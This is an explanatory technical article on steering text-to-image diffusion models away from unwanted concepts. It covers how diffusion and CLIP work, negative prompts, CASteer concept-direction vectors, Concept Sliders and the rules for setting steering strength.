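# Steering diffusion models away from concepts: learned direction vectors, CLIP similarity guidance, and how CLIP fails as a guide

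## How a text-to-image diffusion model and CLIP work

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Flux all work roughly this way. Such models learn from captioned images collected on the web, and they also learn to produce much that their makers or users don't want to see. Stable Diffusion learned from over 2.32 billion English image-text pairs. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) found that it produced nudity, violence and other offensive material, sometimes for prompts that seemed harmless.

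One way to keep a trained diffusion model from drawing something is to find a direction in its internal representations that corresponds to the unwanted thing and subtract that direction during image generation. Another is to use the score from CLIP, a separate model that rates how well an image matches a text, to push the image away from an unwanted description. Both methods depend on how the generator and CLIP work.

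### From noise to image

Much of the later work builds on the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training starts by spoiling real images. The researchers take an image x₀, draw random Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + bₜ·ε, with aₜ² + bₜ² = 1

In their experiments, the step number t runs from 1 to 1,000 and aₜ falls from almost 1 to about 0.006, so almost none of the image remains at the end. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise ε. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and ε.

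Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler (the program that calls the network repeatedly) starts with pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler removes a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise. The result is an image that resembles the training data.

The noise prediction also yields a guess at the finished picture, at any step. Solving the mixing formula for x₀ and putting in the predicted noise ε̂ gives

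x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ·ε̂) / aₜ

The sampler of Ho and colleagues uses this estimate implicitly, since each step moves to a weighted mixture of the current noisy image and x̂₀. The estimate matters for steering because CLIP was trained on clean pictures, so it scores x̂₀ much more reliably than it scores a half-noisy image.

Early in the process, though, x̂₀ is a poor guess. If the noise prediction for one pixel is off by 0.1 late in generation, when aₜ = 0.995 and bₜ = 0.1, the estimated pixel shifts by 0.01. Early on, when aₜ = 0.1 and bₜ = 0.995, the same error shifts it by almost 1, which is half the full pixel range of −1 to 1. Better training cannot remove all of this error. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* that at pure noise the best possible prediction is the mean of the data, and the mean of many different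 pictures is a blur.

Ho and colleagues ran diffusion directly on pixels, which takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that the strongest pixel models of the time took 150 to 1,000 GPU days to train, and that drawing 50,000 samples took about five days on a single high-end GPU. To reduce this, they first trained an encoder to compress images into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, that drops detail too fine for people to notice. Diffusion then runs entirely on the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion works this way. Because CLIP takes pixels, scoring Stable Diffusion's images with CLIP requires decoding the latent estimate first, and any gradient has to pass back through the decoder.

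### How the prompt reaches the picture

A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Rombach and colleagues connected these vectors to a U-Net, a network that shrinks its internal picture of the image in stages and then enlarges it again. The connection runs through cross-attention layers. In such a layer every patch of the image supplies a query vector q, and every text token j supplies a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The layer computes for each patch

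output = Σⱼ wⱼ·vⱼ, where the weights w are the softmax of q·kⱼ / √d

Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and d is the length of the vectors. For example, if the prompt is "a man with glasses" and a patch near the eyes has a weight of 0.7 on the token "glasses" and a total of 0.3 on the other tokens, the output for that patch consists mostly of the value vector for "glasses". A patch in the background may have very different weights.

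This result is called the cross-attention output. It consists of one vector per patch, which the network adds to its current representation of that patch. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in the models it describes, information from the prompt enters only through the cross-attention layers. The cross-attention output is therefore an obvious place to intervene, because changing it changes what the prompt contributes to each patch.

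Some current generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, have no separate cross-attention layers for the prompt. *RefDiT* (2026) describes these two as multimodal diffusion transformers. Esser and colleagues, who designed the architecture for Stable Diffusion 3, argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the model through cross-attention is not ideal. Their model cuts the latent into 2 × 2 patches, turns each patch into a token, and puts the image and text tokens in one sequence. The two kinds of token have separate weights, but a single attention operation runs over all of them. *EDiT* (2025) explains that in this joint attention, image tokens draw on each other and on the prompt, while prompt tokens draw on each other and on the image. A U-Net's cross-attention only carries information from the prompt to the image.

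This change complicates steering in two ways. First, the text vectors change from block to block as information from the image flows into them. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) emphasises this difference from U-Nets, where the text vectors stay fixed. Second, the attention output for a patch now mixes information from the text and the rest of the image, because a single softmax weights both. One can still pick out the terms of the sum that belong to text tokens, but a method written for cross-attention outputs needs some adapting. Not all diffusion transformers have these complications. According to *EDiT*, plain ones keep a separate cross-attention for the prompt.

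Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux also differ in what the network learns to predict. They use rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, with t between 0 and 1. In Esser and colleagues' version, the network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀ instead of the noise. The formula for estimating the clean image is then simpler, x̂₀ = zₜ − t·v.

### Guidance and negative prompts

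Nearly every text-to-image model strengthens the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the label or prompt at random for some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During generation the network runs twice at each step, and the sampler combines the prompt-free prediction ε(∅) with the prompted prediction ε(p):

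ε̃ = ε(∅) + s·(ε(p) − ε(∅))

Ho and Salimans write the guidance formula as (1 + w)·ε(p) − w·ε(∅), where ε(p) is the prediction with the prompt, ε(∅) is the prediction without it, and the guidance scale s equals 1 + w. At s = 1, the formula returns the prompted prediction. Above 1, it goes past the prompted prediction, further away from the unprompted one. If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. Schramowski and colleagues give values up to 20 as typical. At higher scales, the images match the prompt better but vary less. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method.

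An older technique, classifier guidance, pushes the image along the gradient of a separately trained image classifier. Ho and Salimans objected to it partly because following that gradient can amount to an adversarial attack, a change that fools the classifier without improving the picture. Guidance by CLIP's gradient may have the same problem.

Classifier-free guidance turned out to have a second use. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, credit "the community" with the discovery that one can put the prediction for an unwanted text n where the prompt-free prediction used to stand:

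ε̃ = ε(n) + s·(ε(p) − ε(n))

Most software implements a negative prompt this way. The sampler moves away from n and towards p wherever the two texts lead to different predictions, and it moves by more than the difference itself if s is above 1. If the predictions are the same, the bracket is zero and has no effect.

Negative prompts work, but only partly. They are usually tested on I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues drew from what real users had typed into image generators, each with inappropriateness scores from three detectors. Many tests of concept erasure, which means preventing a trained model from producing a chosen concept, also use I2P. It is useful because its prompts can produce nudity or violence without asking for it. In a related experiment in the paper that introduced I2P, over 75% of Stable Diffusion's images for the prompt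 "japanese body" contained explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% over fifty countries. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) ran several models on I2P and found that negative prompts strongly reduced inappropriate images in all of them. A related guidance method called SEGA did better overall, but some prompts still frequently produced such images despite the mitigation.

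Safe Latent Diffusion, the method for which Schramowski and colleagues built I2P, refines the same idea. It computes three predictions at each step: one without a prompt, one for the user's prompt and one for a list of unwanted concepts that begins with "hate, harassment, violence". The sampler subtracts the unwanted part only in the entries where the user's prompt would move the image towards those concepts, and it starts after some steps to preserve the composition. Timing seems to matter for ordinary negative prompts too. Guo and Du cite work by Ban and colleagues in which a negative prompt cancelled the unwanted object only after it had begun to appear, and applying the prompt very early could even produce the object.

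Writing "without glasses" in the prompt often fails to keep glasses out of the image. Guo and Du give the example of "a scientist that is not wearing glasses", which usually yields a scientist with glasses, and does so more often than plain "a scientist". The problem starts in the text encoder, which may give "a dog running" and "a dog not running" almost the same vector. The vectors for "glasses" still reach the cross-attention layers, and "not" does too little to offset them. Retraining the encoder helps somewhat. Guo and Du report that when Park and colleagues put a version of CLIP trained on negations into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, it improved a score for keeping the main subject while leaving out the negated object, though the score stayed below 0.5.

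Negative prompts normally have no effect in models distilled for speed, a problem that has grown with the demand for faster generation. Ordinary models now need around 20 steps. Distillation trains a model to reproduce in a few large steps what the original does in many, which reduces the number to eight or fewer, sometimes one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and Flux Schnell are examples of distilled models. These models normally run without extrapolation, at s = 1 in the formula above, where the negative prompt cancels out: ε(n) + ε(p) − ε(n) = ε(p). Raising s runs the model under conditions it wasn't trained for. Guo and Du tried this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with four steps, a scale of 2.8, a prompt about a capybara in a Canadian winter and the negative prompt "snow". The picture was oversaturated and blended the two texts unnaturally. With so few steps, the sampler also has little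 chance to correct an unwanted object once it has appeared.

The proposed fixes subtract in the attention layers instead of in the final prediction. NASA computes one attention output, Z⁺, for the prompt and another, Z⁻, for the negative prompt, then passes on Z⁺ − α·Z⁻ with a fixed α. Guo and Du's method flips the sign of the negative prompt's value vectors inside the attention operation, which pushes a patch away from the unwanted text more strongly the more closely it matches that text. Both methods resemble subtracting a concept direction from the cross-attention output, but they recompute what they subtract for every image and need no examples collected beforehand.

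### CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a single vector. In a commonly used version, the vector has 512 numbers. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which they gathered by searching for 500,000 words and phrases. The text encoder takes at most 76 tokens. CLIP doesn't generate images itself, but some generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, use its text encoder to process prompts, so it can affect an image even when nobody uses it to score one.

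CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image vector u and the text vector v:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖·‖v‖)

Suppose an image has the vector (2, 1, 2), the text "a dog on grass" has (1, 2, 2) and the text "a red car" has (2, −2, 1). All three vectors have length 3, so the cosine between any two is their dot product divided by 9. The cosine with the image is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.89 for the dog text and (4 − 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.44 for the car text, so the dog text is the better match. Real CLIP values are much lower. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never saw a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and most values lay between about 0 and 0.4.

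Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For each batch they computed the cosine of every image with every caption, over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 were real pairs. For each image, a softmax turns its cosines with all the captions into weights that sum to 1, and it does the same for each caption across all the images. The loss falls as more of the weight goes to the true partner. Before the softmax, the cosines are multiplied by a factor that CLIP learns during training, which starts at about 14 and can rise to 100. For example, if there are only two captions, the right one with a cosine of 0.30 and a wrong one with 0.20, the right caption gets about 81% of the weight at a factor of 14 and more than 99.9% at 100.

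So a gap of 0.1 between two cosines can be decisive, even though the scale runs from −1 to 1. The absolute level means little, because adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch would leave the loss unchanged. Most of the 32,767 wrong captions for each image in a batch describe something else altogether, so an encoder can reject them without getting word order or negation right. This is one plausible source of CLIP's errors. The whole calculation from pixels to cosine is differentiable, so a sampler can compute how each pixel would have to change to raise or lower the similarity.

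Hessel and colleagues used the cosine to measure how well a caption fits an image. Their CLIPScore is 2.5 × max(cos, 0). The factor 2.5 only stretches the usual range to roughly 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75. On a set of photographs with expert ratings, CLIPScore agreed with the human judges better than older measures that compare a caption with reference captions. Image-generation researchers adopted it to check whether a picture fits its prompt, though the scale varies between papers. The "CLIP scores" that Esser and colleagues report, for example, lie between 0.20 and 0.26 and appear to be cosines without the 2.5 factor.

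The other standard measure is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017). It measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones by comparing the mean and covariance of an image classifier's internal features for each set. Lower is better, and in Heusel and colleagues' tests FID rose steadily as they blurred the images or added noise. The calculation doesn't use the prompt, so a model can do well on FID and badly on CLIP score, or the reverse. In Esser and colleagues' comparison of training recipes on the ImageNet photo collection, the recipe with the highest CLIP score, 0.256, had an FID of 80, while another with a CLIP score of 0.253 had an FID of 44.

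## Learning a concept direction from prompts with and without the concept

A concept direction, or steering vector, is a vector v for one place inside the generator, such as the cross-attention output of one layer at one denoising step. It has as many entries as the representation h at that place. Replacing h with h + α·v, while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same, should make the concept stronger in the picture when α is positive and weaker when α is negative. α is called the steering strength.

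Some directions also detect the concept, in that the dot product of v and h is large for patches that show it and small elsewhere. A vector can be a good detector and still fail to steer. For instance, a vector that responds to faces may seem to detect glasses only because most faces in the test images have them. CASteer needs a vector that both detects and steers, because it measures how much of the concept a patch contains before subtracting anything.

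### How CASteer builds a direction

Gaintseva and colleagues start from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they name the concept. For each cartoon character, they make 50 pairs by taking class names from the ImageNet photo collection and adding the character to one prompt in each pair, as in "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small songbird). For nudity and other concepts that involve people, they combine 15 subjects, such as "a girl" or "two men", with 14 settings, such as "on a beach" or "playing guitar". This gives 210 pairs, including "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach".

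The model draws both images of a pair from the same random seed, and the program saves the cross-attention output of every patch, in every layer i and at every denoising step t. It then averages these outputs over all patches and all pairs, separately for the prompts with the concept (m⁺) and those without it (m⁻), and subtracts:

dᵢₜ = m⁺ᵢₜ − m⁻ᵢₜ

Each layer gets its own vector for each step, so a model that takes 50 steps has 50 vectors per layer. The method doesn't change the model or require training.

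The last step is normalisation, which scales d to length 1 without changing its direction. Suppose the outputs have only two entries, with an average of (5, 3) for the Snoopy prompts and (2, −1) for the others. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Gaintseva and colleagues print a formula, in both the text and the algorithm, that divides by the squared length instead. That would give (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2.

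Their reasoning requires a unit vector, because they treat the dot product of the direction and a patch's output as the length of a projection, which is correct only if the direction has length 1. Their rule for the steering strength also uses the vector twice, once to measure and once to subtract, so in this example the printed formula would remove only 1/25 of the intended amount. If the raw difference were shorter than 1, it would remove too much. They call the operation L2 normalisation, which ordinarily means dividing by the length, so the square is probably a misprint, but anyone who reimplements the method from the formula should still check.

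The shared seed matters most at the first step, when both runs start from identical noise and any difference between them comes from the text. After that the two pictures diverge, and the saved outputs also reflect differences in pose or background. Vectors from the first step alone work nearly as well on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the larger SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues compute the vectors in a single step on its distilled version, SDXL-Turbo, and reuse them at all 30 steps of the full model. One pair takes 8 seconds on a V100 GPU, so 50 pairs take about 7 minutes and 210 take 28.

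They also tried steering other parts of the network. Steering the key and value vectors inside cross-attention had less effect, and steering the outputs of individual attention heads worked about as well as steering the combined output. Steering anything outside the cross-attention layers produced images unlike those the model normally generates. This probably has more to do with how they built the vectors than with where directions exist, because other researchers have steered Stable Diffusion successfully from a layer outside cross-attention.

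There is also a theoretical argument for editing the cross-attention outputs instead of the prompt's embedding (the list of vectors from the text encoder). A small change δe to the embedding changes the outputs by roughly G·δe, where G is a matrix of derivatives. The output changes that can be made this way lie in a subspace, typically a low-dimensional one. Direct edits to the outputs can produce all of these changes and others outside the subspace, so the best edit to the outputs is at least as good as the best edit to the embedding. However, the theorem compares only the best possible edits, while CASteer gives every patch in a layer the same direction, which is an average and not an optimum. The theorem therefore doesn't show that CASteer beats a well-fitted direction in the text embedding.

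### Directions fitted by optimisation

CASteer measures how activations differ between prompts with and without the concept, then subtracts that difference on the assumption that this will remove the concept. Other methods search for a vector that removes it.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, worked in the bottleneck of the U-Net, its middle layer, where the internal picture is smallest. To learn "female", they first generate images from the prompt "a photo of a female face". They add noise to these images and have the frozen model predict it, but with the prompt "a photo of a face" and with an unknown vector c added to the bottleneck activations. They then look for the c that minimises the usual training loss:

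c* = argmin Σ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, "a photo of a face", c)‖²

The prompt no longer mentions the person's sex, but the images still show it, so the error is lowest when c supplies the missing information. But c will also supply anything else the images share that the shorter prompt leaves out, such as long hair or make-up. Li, Shen and colleagues learn a single vector for all denoising steps. It covers the flattened activations of the whole layer, with separate entries for each position in the picture, so it could store where a face usually appears as well as what it looks like. CASteer averages over patches, so it can't store positions.

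To remove sexual content, they generated images from the prompt "a gorgeous person" with the negative prompt "sexual". They then fitted a vector to those images using the same prompt without the negative prompt, so the vector had to learn the negative prompt's effect. They add this vector during generation. They report that learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it was less effective.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, look for a direction in the model's weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices, W = W₀ + α·BA. The training objective needs a target prompt c, such as "person", a positive prompt c₊, such as "old person", and a negative prompt c₋, such as "young person". The original model produces a noise prediction for each, and these combine into

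ε* = ε(c) + η·(ε(c₊) − ε(c₋))

The adapted model receives only the target prompt. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes this baseline's loss as the mean squared error between the adapted model's prediction and the combination. The derivation starts from the goal of multiplying each image's probability under c by (P(c₊|X)/P(c₋|X))^η. Bayes' rule makes each term in the ratio proportional to P(X|c₊) or P(X|c₋) divided by P(X), which cancels. The gradient of the factor's logarithm is then η times the difference between two scores, and a diffusion model's noise prediction is a rescaled score.

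The bracketed term has the same form as the one in classifier-free guidance with a negative prompt. Training a slider amounts to running that guidance in advance and storing its effect in the weights. Afterwards, α sets the steering strength without retraining or extra predictions at each step.

A slider is close to a concept direction in the sense used here, but not the same. If the matrices have rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter changes the layer's output for an input x by α·b·(a·x), which is the fixed vector b multiplied by an amount that depends on the input. Sliders normally have a higher rank. *CASL* (2026) uses rank 4 for its Concept Sliders baseline and leaves out the cross-attention layers, while *FreeSliders* describes adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices of attention layers. So the method isn't tied to one part of the network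 the way CASteer is.

Sliders can also be trained on pairs of images, which helps with features that are hard to describe in words, such as the shape of an eyebrow. The adapter learns to denoise the "before" image when its sign is negative and the "after" image when its sign is positive. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses a similar method in a recent image editor, where the adapter's sign turns the lights in a scene on or off.

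The text embedding itself is a third place to look. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, first tried the simplest construction, the CLIP text embedding of "a person wearing clothes" minus that of "a person". Adding or subtracting such differences did change nudity and gender, but it changed other attributes as well, and the pictures no longer resembled the originals. They then fitted a vector d so that the model's prediction with the shifted prompt, ε(c + d), matched a guided prediction:

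ψ = ε(∅) ± w·(ε(c₀) − ε(∅))

Here c is a base prompt such as "a person", c₀ names the concept, such as "a male person", and w is the guidance strength. With the plus sign, d is trained to steer towards the concept, and with the minus sign, away from it. The vector shifts the embedding of the entire prompt, so it doesn't depend on finding a forbidden word.

Li, Chen and colleagues criticise the bottleneck method for needing many images and for a reconstruction loss that may bring background noise into the vector. Their target avoids the fixed set of images, but like Concept Sliders, it copies the model's guidance and therefore its associations. If the prediction for "old person" leans towards men, an age slider will learn to lean that way too.

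### What changes in multimodal transformers

CASteer requires a separate cross-attention output, which Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux don't have. Gaintseva and colleagues list this as a limitation and did not test such models. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 by applying it to the text tokens.

Their prompt pairs replace the concept instead of leaving it out. For example, "a photo of Taylor Swift" is paired with "a photo of a Caucasian woman". They run both prompts and record the text token vectors after a middle block (block 10 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3.5), halfway through denoising. For each prompt, they sum the vectors of only the tokens that differ between the two prompts. They then subtract the unwanted sum from the safe one, average over the pairs, divide the result by its length and scale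 it to a chosen length. This vector points from the unwanted concept to the safe one, so they add it to all text tokens in blocks 3 to 10 at every denoising step.

Text tokens have a practical advantage over image tokens. In this model, a prompt has 154 or 333 tokens, and it is easy to see which ones differ between two prompts. A 1024 × 1024 image has 4,096 tokens, and one would have to average over all of them, as CASteer does, or find the relevant region first.

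Li, Wang and colleagues chose the middle block after adding random noise to one block at a time. Noise in early blocks made the picture unrecognisable, noise in late blocks altered only fine details, and noise in the middle damaged the subject itself, such as Taylor Swift's face. They conclude that vectors from late blocks have a negligible effect, but their measurements don't fully support this. For celebrities, a face detector's score fell from 0.602 without steering to 0.020 with the middle-block vector and 0.025 with late-block vectors. The late-block vectors were clearly worse only for art styles. Early-block vectors removed the celebrities more thoroughly, with a score of 0.002, but the images looked worse. Several blocks seem to contain a usable direction, and the middle one seems to give the best compromise between removing the concept and preserving image quality.

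In another test, they built a separate vector for each of the first ten blocks and added each one to the block it came from. This worked about as well as the single vector, which they think suggests that the directions agree across blocks. The evidence is indirect, because two different vectors can remove the same celebrity. Measuring the cosine similarity between the vectors would test this more directly.

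They say one vector works at every step because rectified flow follows a straight path from noise to image, which should keep the required shift constant. This may help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the bottleneck vector of Li, Shen and colleagues and the SDXL-Turbo vectors of Gaintseva and colleagues also work unchanged at every step, in models that don't use rectified flow.

### Negative prompts, weight editing and sparse autoencoders

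Developers compute a concept direction before the user enters a prompt, whereas the model recomputes its prediction for a negative prompt at every step. The direction therefore takes little compute to apply and is easy to inspect, but only its strength can be adapted to a prompt that the developers didn't foresee.

Weight editing methods such as UCE change the model permanently. UCE alters the cross-attention matrices so that an unwanted word leads to acceptable features. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that such edits target specific words and work less well on related ones. A concept direction comes from activations, so in principle it can act on an image that shows the concept even when the prompt doesn't name it.

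Steering activations can be equivalent to editing weights. The last operation in an SDXL cross-attention layer is multiplication by a matrix W. If s is a unit vector and the method simply removes the component along s, replacing W with (I − s·sᵀ)·W gives the same result without extra computation. The new matrix equals W − s·(sᵀW), a rank-one change with the same form as the smallest possible LoRA update. In this case, CASteer is a weight edit that differs from others only in how it is found.

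Sparse autoencoders find directions without prompt pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector, or feature, is a direction that may represent a concept such as a painting style. Cywiński and Deja's method, SAeUron, uses these features for concept erasure. Gaintseva and colleagues complain that sparse autoencoders are unstable, need extensive training and don't let the user decide in advance which concepts will be available. They make these complaints when introducing a rival method, not as experimental results. The last complaint follows from how the method works, because the features are determined during training and someone has to match them to concepts afterwards.

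### The argument for subtracting averages

The reasoning behind CASteer becomes easier to check as a formula. Let h(p) be the activation for a prompt p, and suppose that adding the concept to the prompt has this effect:

h(p with the concept) = h(p) + a·v + r(p)

Here v is the same for all prompts, a is the amount of the concept, and r(p) is every other change, such as a different pose or background. Averaging the difference over many pairs gives a·v plus the average of r. If the other changes have no common tendency, their average shrinks by the square root of the number of pairs, or a factor of about 7 for 50 pairs, which leaves the direction v.

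This works only if the concept has roughly the same linear effect in every prompt, so that a single direction v can represent it. The concept must also be the only difference that recurs across the pairs, and averaging must preserve what makes it recognisable.

The best evidence for linearity is that steering works in several architectures and at several places within them. Gaintseva and colleagues also found that, in one SDXL layer, the dot product with the Snoopy vector was high for the patches that became Snoopy and low throughout the pictures of Pikachu and a dog. When they replaced the cross-attention outputs entirely with the vectors for a concept, the model drew the concept. The vectors therefore contain the concept and can detect it, though both observations rest on selected pictures.

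Gaintseva and colleagues also computed vectors for 3,000 words and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that places similar vectors close together. The plot had structure similar to that of word embeddings, which suggests that the vectors carry meaning. But UMAP distorts the space when it reduces it to two dimensions, and a cluster of related words doesn't show whether doubling a vector doubles the strength of its concept.

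Some findings count against treating a concept as a single straight line. Li, Shen and colleagues found that reversing the learned vector for "sexual" worked less well than learning "anti-sexual" directly, although the two should work equally well if the concept were one line. The two vectors came from different training images, so noise in the fitting may explain part of the gap. Gandikota and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which the geometry of the latent space changed with the denoising step and the prompt, so that each image needed its own directions. Li, Shen and colleagues cite similar work to support nearly the opposite claim, that directions carry over to diverse prompts. Both may be partly right, and a direction may be a good approximation near the prompts it came from and a worse one further away.

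Steering one cross-attention layer of SDXL had almost no visible effect, so Li, Wang and colleagues had to steer several consecutive blocks. "The direction for Snoopy" is therefore a set of vectors rather than a single vector. The linear assumption has to hold approximately in each layer, and the errors can add up.

The requirement that pairs differ only in the concept seems to us the weakest part of the argument, because language and training data tie concepts together. When Gaintseva and colleagues generated images from the "hat" vectors alone, every image showed a girl or woman in a hat. They describe the hat pairs as having the form "a girl with a hat" and "a girl". Subtracting one prompt from the other doesn't remove the girl, probably because the text encoder uses the preceding words to compute the vector for "hat". That vector then already contains some of "girl", and the prompt without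 the hat has no corresponding token to subtract.

The Snoopy vectors have a similar problem, but its source is different. They produced a boy with Snoopy, although the prompt pairs combined Snoopy with animals and objects. The boy must come from what the model learned about Snoopy in training, so better wording in the prompts would not have removed him. Snoopy is also a cartoon, so the direction may include cartoon drawing in general. Steering away from it would then affect images of Mickey Mouse more than images of a dog.

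Gandikota and colleagues measured this kind of entanglement by training an age slider on SDXL and counting how often it changed a person's race or gender. With a plain pair of prompts, this happened in 36% of images. They then wrote an "old" and a "young" prompt for each of several races and trained on the sum of the differences. The rate fell to 10%, and the edited images also stayed closer to the originals. This is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters a great deal, but the remedy is incomplete and requires knowing in advance which attributes to protect.

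The other methods involve similar choices, which their papers don't always discuss. Pairing Taylor Swift with "a Caucasian woman" keeps race and gender out of the difference. If she were paired with "a person", the direction would include both, and steering away from it would make the model less likely to generate women in general. Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge that choosing pairs takes domain knowledge and may introduce human bias.

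To test how many prompt pairs to average over, Gaintseva and colleagues built Snoopy vectors for Stable Diffusion 1.4 three times at each number of pairs, using different seeds and prompt sets that didn't overlap. The results were stable, and using more than 50 pairs brought little improvement. This makes it unlikely that the direction depends on a few particular prompts. But all the sets appear to follow the same template, an ImageNet class plus Snoopy, so a bias in the template would affect all of them, and adding pairs would not reduce it. Comparing vectors built from different templates would be more informative.

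The printed algorithm also draws the starting noise once, before looping over the pairs, so all pairs in a set seem to share one seed. Averaging over the pairs would then not remove effects specific to that seed. The stable results across different seeds suggest that this does little harm for Snoopy.

Averaging over patches discards position, which helps because Snoopy can appear anywhere in the picture. It also mixes the patches that show the concept with those that don't. If Snoopy covers a fifth of the picture and the background patches change a quarter as much as his do, both contribute equally to the average (0.2 × 1 and 0.8 × 0.25). Normalisation can't undo this, because it changes only the length of the vector. The problem should be worse for small objects, such as glasses, than for art styles, which cover the whole picture.

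Averaging is most questionable for broad concepts. For inappropriate content in general, Gaintseva and colleagues build a vector for each type, including hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and take the mean. If seven unit vectors were perpendicular, their mean would have a cosine of only 1/√7, or about 0.38, with each of them. Real categories overlap, so the real cosine is probably higher, but the mean still matches none of them exactly. Gaintseva and colleagues recognise this problem for unrelated concepts such as Snoopy and nudity, so they keep those vectors separate, make them perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, and remove each in turn.

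## Setting the strength of a concept direction during generation

A concept direction determines what to subtract from an activation, but not how much. Subtracting too little leaves the concept in the picture, and subtracting too much degrades the picture. The right amount also varies within an image. When the concept is Snoopy, for example, the patches that show him need a large change and the background needs little or none.

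### Four rules for subtracting a direction

The simplest rule subtracts the same multiple of the direction v from the cross-attention output h of every patch:

h′ = h − α·v

Gaintseva and colleagues point out that no single α suits every prompt. "A furious man" contains more anger than "an angry man", for example. CASteer therefore subtracts β times the projection v·h, its measure of how much of the concept a patch contains:

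h′ = h − β·(v·h)·v

At β = 1, the component of h along v disappears. At β = 2, it changes sign, which reflects h across the plane perpendicular to v and preserves the norm of h. CASteer uses β = 2 in all its main experiments.

Clipping restricts the change to patches with a positive projection:

h′ = h − β·max(v·h, 0)·v

Suppose v = (1, 0). One patch has the activation (3, 4) and contains the concept, and another has (−1, 4) and lacks it. The rules change them as follows:

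| Rule | (3, 4) becomes | (−1, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, α = 2 | (1, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| Projection, β = 1 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Reflection, β = 2 | (−3, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Clipped reflection, β = 2 | (−3, 4) | (−1, 4) |

The fixed rule leaves some of the concept in (3, 4) and needlessly changes (−1, 4). Reflection removes the concept from (3, 4) but turns −1 into 1, which adds the concept to a patch that lacked it. Clipping prevents this. Without clipping, the rule multiplies the component along v by 1 − β, so the problem grows with β. At β = 4, (−1, 4) becomes (3, 4), the same value the patch with the concept had before steering.

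Changing β doesn't affect the part of a patch perpendicular to v, so the second entry is 4 in every row of the table and would stay 4 at any β. Gaintseva and colleagues prefer β = 2 because a reflection preserves the norm and so, they argue, keeps the perpendicular part intact. Only the preserved norm is special to β = 2 (the patch with the concept keeps its length of 5, compared with 4 after projection). Preserving the norm may still be useful, because transformer blocks usually rescale activations before processing them further, so a change in length could make a patch's other features relatively stronger or weaker.

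The printed algorithm for erasure leaves out β, so an implementation that follows it literally would apply a strength of 1 instead of 2.

### CASteer's tests of the rules

To test whether measuring the concept matters, Gaintseva and colleagues compared the fixed rule and the projection rule for erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 800 images from prompts that name Snoopy and computed the CLIP score for "Snoopy", which was 78.5 without steering. The fixed rule lowered it to 76.3 at α = 1 and 72.7 at α = 2, while the projection rule lowered it to 45.8 at β = 2. These scores appear to be CLIPScores multiplied by 100, so they correspond to cosines of about 0.31 without steering and 0.18 with the projection rule.

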